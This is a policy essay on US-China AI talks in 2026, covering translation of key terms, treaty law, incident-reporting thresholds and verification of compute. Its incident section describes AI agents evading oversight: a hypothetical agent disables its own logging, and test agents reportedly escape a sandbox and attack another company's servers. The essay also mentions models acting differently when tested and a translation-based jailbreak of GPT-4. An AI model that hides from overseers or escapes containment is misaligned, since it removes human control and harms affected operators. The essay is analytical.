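Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general, while researchers reserve it for AI far beyond human ability. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would replace "AI" with "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. This account comes from *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, which adds that he signed no executive order.

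An "SI incident" in the White House text could therefore involve an ordinary chatbot if "SI" has Trump's meaning, but under the researchers' meaning it would require a system more advanced than any on the market, and the channel might go unused for years. The White House almost certainly meant "SI" in Trump's sense. A Chinese translator who wrote *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), the usual Chinese term for the researchers' concept, would lead readers to understand it in the researchers' sense.

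According to CBS News, the White House said both presidents had agreed to use the new term. Stan (2026) reported this as fact in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. China's own texts don't support the claim, and Xi spoke of "AI dialogue" when he met Trump on 24 September. Huxiu's writer reports that the Chinese foreign ministry later said it respected the American wording, and points out that this doesn't mean China adopted it.

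On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, told an audience in New York about "a new dialogue with China on SI", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an English report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sputnik's Chinese service translated "SI" as *rengong zhineng*, the ordinary Chinese word for AI, and "a new dialogue" as "a new round of dialogue". The ordinary word probably conveys Bessent's meaning better than a literal translation would have, but "a new round" makes a new dialogue sound like a continuation of older talks.

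### The November meeting

Bessent hoped the November talks would cover how each country tests advanced models before release and how to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had also discussed superintelligence, but without going into a specific definition. The White House had named a dialogue after the term two months earlier, but the presidents apparently still hadn't agreed on what it meant.

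According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI *anquan* rules together. The article's headline uses "measures" instead of "rules". The Chinese text doesn't show which English word Trump used for *anquan*.

These reports concern the presidents and leave unclear whether the officials' dialogue held a separate session. CGKhabar's *अमेरिका-चीन में सैन्य AI पर बड़ा समझौता* (2026), an article on an Indian regional news site, describes a further understanding that humans would oversee military AI. That would be a major agreement, and one regional outlet is weak evidence for it. Two days before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had announced who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

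### Earlier official talks

Two weeks after China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to start government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they described the subject differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) has "AI risk and safety" in its title. The Chinese foreign ministry's agenda, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), was broader and included "global governance" and "other issues of respective concern", which turned out to include American chip controls. The meeting produced no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the two sides' accounts.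 The Americans reported raising the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese reported objecting to American restrictions on their AI industry.

The two governments had also sent different kinds of people to Geneva, a problem that better interpreters would have done little to solve. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

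In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, this was the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI before the 2026 talks. The promise may have been easier to word than most because it covers what humans will do, whatever software advises them, and so doesn't need a definition of AI.

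The next agreement came from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue to promote AI development and improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent described a narrower purpose, a "protocol" for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

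On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was changing its position on AI governance. The journalist said China had favoured a broad, multilateral approach, while the new arrangement seemed to reflect the American preference for a limited one. The spokesman replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. He didn't say which approach the new dialogue followed.

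### When both language versions are law

The September texts are two separate announcements, and treaty law doesn't govern them. If the governments turned them into a treaty, they would probably sign it in English and Chinese and make both texts authentic, which means that each has legal force in its own right. Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties explains how to read such a pair:

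1. Both texts have equal authority, unless the parties agree that one of them prevails.
2. A version in any other language is authentic only if the parties agree that it is.
3. Readers presume that the terms have the same meaning in each authentic text.
4. If a comparison still shows a difference after the usual methods of interpretation, readers adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's purpose.

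China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it but never ratified it, though American officials treat many of its rules as customary law.

The United States lost a case that depended partly on a difference between the English and French texts of a treaty. In 1999 the International Court of Justice told it to try to prevent the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen on death row in Arizona, until the court had ruled. Arizona executed him anyway. The English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the equally authentic French text says *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". In 2001 the judges applied the rule in Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties and considered the statute's purpose. They concluded that such orders are binding, because a court can't settle a dispute properly if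 one side is free to destroy what is in dispute before the ruling.

Suppose a treaty used "SI incidents" in English and "AI incidents" in Chinese. If the United States could show that it uses "SI" for all AI, the two texts would mean the same thing. If "SI" meant only superintelligence, the English text would be much narrower. In the Mavrommatis case of 1924, an international court faced with a wide text and a narrow one chose the narrower meaning because it was compatible with both. By that reasoning, China would lose most of what its own text seemed to cover. But the lawyers who drafted the Vienna Convention didn't accept this as a general rule, and a court that looked to the treaty's purpose might prefer the wider meaning.

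*Anquan* would raise the same problem in reverse. If the English text covered "AI safety incidents" and the Chinese text covered *anquan* incidents, the theft of a model's weights would clearly fall under the Chinese text but perhaps not the English one. A court would be unlikely to decide the question, since neither country accepts the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction. The two governments would have to settle it themselves, probably while arguing about a particular theft.

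### How arms control treaties define their terms

Arms control negotiators avoid many of these quarrels by defining terms inside the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which binds both China and the United States, has six authentic texts, including Chinese and English. Its lists of controlled chemicals give a registry number beside each name, so sarin is 107-44-8 in every language. The lists can't cover poisons not yet invented, so the convention also has a general clause. Under it, a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, and holds an amount suited to that purpose. Applying this clause still depends on its wording and on someone's judgement about the owner's intentions.

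Negotiators can also agree on a definition that is easy to check but not strictly accurate. New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in February 2026, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry many more. This meant inspectors didn't have to look inside every aircraft or argue about its likely load.

Even careful definitions can fail when a government wants a different result. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the 1972 treaty on missile defence that allowed the United States to test space-based weapons most people had thought the treaty banned. Many of the administration's opponents were American senators who had read the same English text as the administration.

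A few AI terms, such as the model and number of chips in a building, could work like registry numbers, but "incident" could not.

### Three incidents, two sets of definitions

The alert channel would probably depend on wording more than the two governments' other agreements do. According to Huxiu, American media reported that it would cover only incidents that could seriously threaten national security. Their examples included AI that escapes control and does damage; help with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons; leaked technology; and attacks on critical facilities. The September texts contain no such threshold and don't specify whether the governments would apply it separately or jointly.

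Incident channels need some threshold for reporting. Huxiu cites a British count of 1,664 cases of AI escaping control by 9 August 2026, including 306 in July. If both governments reported every case at July's rate, officials would receive about ten alerts a day and would soon stop reading them.

The outcome for an event depends on whose definitions the officials use. The table applies three tests to three invented events. The first two tests are the unofficial definitions of "loss of control" that American and Chinese experts wrote for their parallel glossaries, and the third is the reported threshold.

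| Event | American definition | Chinese definition | Reported threshold | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model hides from its overseers for six hours inside one company | Loss of control | Loss of control | Probably not met | No report |
| Extremists learn from a model how to make a nerve agent | Misuse | Loss of control | Met | Both countries would report it, under different headings |
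| A chatbot spreads political content that China bans | Neither loss of control nor misuse | Arguable | Not met for Washington, possibly met for Beijing | No American report, and perhaps a Chinese complaint |

In the first event, an American company's agent switches off its own logging and works unseen until an engineer notices. The event meets the American definition because nobody could oversee the agent, and the Chinese one because the agent left its intended path. But the agent did no damage outside the company, so American officials could reasonably keep quiet. If Chinese officials then read about it in a newspaper, they might think the Americans had broken a promise. The answer changes once an agent reaches other people's computers. Huxiu describes a case from July 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's test agents got out of their sandbox and some attacked the servers of Hugging Face,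 an American company. Both definitions cover this case too, but officials would still have to decide whether an attack on one American company threatens national security.

Both governments would want to know about the second event, but the heading it is reported under could mislead them. A Chinese official might report a *shikong*, which an interpreter would correctly translate as "loss of control". American engineers could then spend the first hours looking for a system that no longer obeys its operators, when the actual danger was a group of people with a recipe.

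In the third event, an American chatbot that people in China reach through resellers tells thousands of them that Taiwan is a country. Its makers see nothing wrong with the answer. China's chatbot standard treats such an answer as an *anquan* risk, and a Chinese official could sincerely call it a threat to national security. But it may not fit the Chinese glossary's definition of loss of control, because the model is doing what its makers intended. The same answer from a Chinese company's model would fit better, but Beijing would have little reason to tell Washington about it.

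Chinese writers do include problems of this kind when they discuss the dialogue. The Beijing news site Qianlong ran a commentary on the September agreement that lists false information first among AI's risks, ahead of privacy leaks, discrimination and malicious use. After the 2023 summit, Tsinghua researchers proposed talks on AI's effects on social governance, along with crime and terrorism, in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Neither text proposes sending political content through an alert channel, so the third event may never arise.

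A real incident from the spring of 2026 would be hard to classify. Huxiu, citing CNN, describes how an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship's voyage, and the chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. People had believed a false claim from a chatbot that was still under human control. Xinhua's English bulletin *Urgent* (2026) uses "AI-related incidents" instead of "AI incidents", and that wording would cover this case more easily.

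A reporting form could avoid many of these problems by asking what happened instead of what kind of incident it was. It could ask whether the system is still running, whether it has reached computers in the other country, and whether anyone ordered it to do so. The last question may be the most urgent. A Tsinghua expert quoted by Concordia AI warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a deliberate attack, and a paper from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy raises the same concern about cyber incidents. In those cases the first message has to be that nobody intended the incident. That message doesn't require an agreed definition of AI, but the other government has to believe it.

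Kyle Chan of Brookings proposes that the two sides start with what he calls "selective sharing", discussing a few incidents, including ones already in the news, before they negotiate detailed reporting duties (*Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, China Daily, 2026). Discussing past incidents would give officials shared examples to compare new events with, even if they never agreed on a general definition of an incident.

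### What inspectors could check without agreeing on words

A treaty limiting AI development would also need verification, a way for each party to check that the others comply. Some parts of verification depend heavily on language and others hardly at all.

The parties first have to decide what the treaty covers. The consultant Paul Triolo expected American and Chinese officials to begin with "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. If they define such a model as one with dangerous capabilities, they will argue about what "dangerous" means. A numerical threshold is easier to translate, such as the one in California's AI safety law, SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Even then, the law has to specify that later fine-tuning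 counts towards the total, because otherwise a developer could train a model to just below the limit and call the rest of the training fine-tuning.

Next, each country declares its sites and equipment, under headings that need definitions. "Data centre" might or might not include a university's computer room or a military bunker, and one Nvidia chip doesn't equal one Huawei chip. A draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025 deals with the second problem by expressing every chip's computing power in Nvidia H100s.

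Inspectors can then check the declarations against physical evidence, the step where language matters least. An inspector who knows no Chinese could use a site's electricity meter to estimate how long its chips would take to pass California's threshold. Suppose a country declares a site that draws 100 megawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the site could power roughly 70,000 of them. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. Together the chips would perform 2.8 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and pass the threshold in about 41 days.

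The calculation shows only what the site could do, since the same chips could have spent those 41 days answering customers' questions. It is technically much harder for inspectors to find out what the chips were running. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), describe six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Much of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), argue that giving inspectors more physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology.

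Language barriers matter for verification methods that rely on people. An engineer in Hangzhou who wants to report a hidden training run needs a contact who speaks Chinese. An inspector who interviews staff through an interpreter may miss the difference between "we didn't train that model" and "we didn't train that model here".

Test results depend even more on wording, because the parties have to agree on what a model must not do and how to tell whether it did. The two countries already judge chemical risks differently. The language of the questions can also change the answers. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and GPT-4 gave usable answers to 79 percent of them in at least one of those languages. Developers have improved their safeguards since then, but a joint test would still need questions in both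 Chinese and English.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether a discrepancy is a violation. If a site has 2,000 more chips than its owner declared, the count is clear in any language, but it doesn't show whether the extra chips are spares, a clerical error or a secret project.

Measurement can narrow the two countries' disputes, mostly to how they use the chips and how they judge the resulting models, which are the matters that worry safety researchers most. Huxiu's writer makes a similar point about the alert channel. Inspectors and satellites can count warheads, but only the company or government involved knows how serious an AI incident was, and no outside body can check its account.

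### Terms first, measurement first, or deliberate vagueness

Huxiu's commentary makes a good argument for agreeing on terms first. The writer explains that China insists on reciprocity, and that if only one side defines a reportable incident, the channel becomes a way to apply pressure at will rather than a way to communicate. But agreeing on terms would take time. American and Chinese experts took almost a year to go from choosing glossary terms to publishing their first definitions, even though they didn't have to agree on them. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, also doubts that AI is ready for arms control, because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the necessary data, according to China Daily. Shared definitions wouldn't remove that difference in how they see the risks.

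Others would begin with what both countries can measure or test. Sheehan told the same Brookings event that technical exchanges could improve safety practices without binding limits. He mentioned methods for testing loss of control and for testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Engineers can compare sandboxes by looking at what gets out of them. This approach is weakest on political questions, such as which results should stop a release. Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin after the Shenzhen summit, thinks the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, which officials can't decide from measurements alone.

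The third possibility is to leave some words vague on purpose, as the two countries did over Taiwan. In the communiqué that established diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and Taiwan is part of it. To an American diplomat, this means noting the position without endorsing it. The Chinese text uses *chengren* (承认), which can mean "acknowledge" but is also the standard diplomatic word for "recognise". The same communiqué uses it where the United States recognises the government in Beijing. The Shanghai Communiqué of 1972 had used a weaker term for "acknowledges", *renshi dao* (认识到), "is aware".

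American senators noticed the change. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, told them in 1979 that "we regard the English text as being the binding text." The Chinese government has continued to rely on the Chinese text. Both governments could defend the agreement at home, and they have maintained diplomatic relations for more than 47 years, although they still argue about what the United States accepted.

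The two names of the 2026 dialogue work in much the same way, though nobody has shown that the drafters planned it. Trump got his preferred term, Xi didn't have to adopt it, and officials can meet under either name. Ambiguity is an easy solution for a title, but it would be dangerous in the rules for the alert channel. The United States doesn't routinely have to decide whether it has "recognised" a claim to Taiwan, whereas an official who learns that an AI agent has broken into a foreign power grid has to decide at once whether to call. If both sides have left "incident" vague, each official will probably choose the reading that avoids embarrassment.

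### Whether mistrust is the bigger obstacle

Many people close to the talks think language is a minor problem compared with mistrust. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written before the May summit by a participant in unofficial exchanges, calls trust the biggest obstacle. Many Chinese analysts ask why they should believe American safety proposals are about shared security when Washington also treats China as a rival and restricts its access to chips. They also fear that Congress or a later president would abandon any agreement after China had made concessions.

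The same newsletter describes a dispute about inspection that a glossary could not settle, because both sides already understand the problem. Some Chinese experts worry that joint tests of Chinese models would let American intelligence collect company secrets and sensitive government data. They would probably consider any inspection of a model's weights and code unacceptable. But if outsiders can only question a finished model, each side may doubt that the other is keeping its promises. A procedure like "managed access" under the Chemical Weapons Convention might help, since it lets a country cover sensitive equipment while inspectors check the rest. Monitoring devices that confirm a fact about a training run without revealing the model might also help.

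Events around the 2026 summits also support the view that mistrust is the bigger obstacle. On 8 September, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their answers, according to Huxiu. BigGo Finance reported that the US tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over chips and export controls were still open afterwards. These disagreements are about interests, so even a perfect translation would not have resolved them.

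Mistrust makes wording more important. Friendly governments can leave a term undefined and sort out problems by telephone. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little, which is one reason their arms treaties had such long lists of definitions. A suspicious reader also takes a vague term in its worst sense. An American might see a channel for *shikong* as an attempt to widen the agenda, and a Chinese official might think one for "SI incidents" was meant to exclude everything that has happened so far.

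In September 2026, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua addressed both audiences with an English article in Foreign Policy and a Chinese version on Tsinghua's website. The English title is *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The Chinese headline reads roughly "China and the US should jointly advance AI *anquan*", followed by a call for practical cooperation alongside competition. It omits the mention of distrust and uses "should" instead of "can". Editors often write headlines, so Xiao may not have chosen this wording. The Chinese page also includes the English original.

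The alert channel could partly show how much language matters. If the two governments agree on a list of reportable events and a serious one still goes unreported, the cause will be something other than a vague definition.
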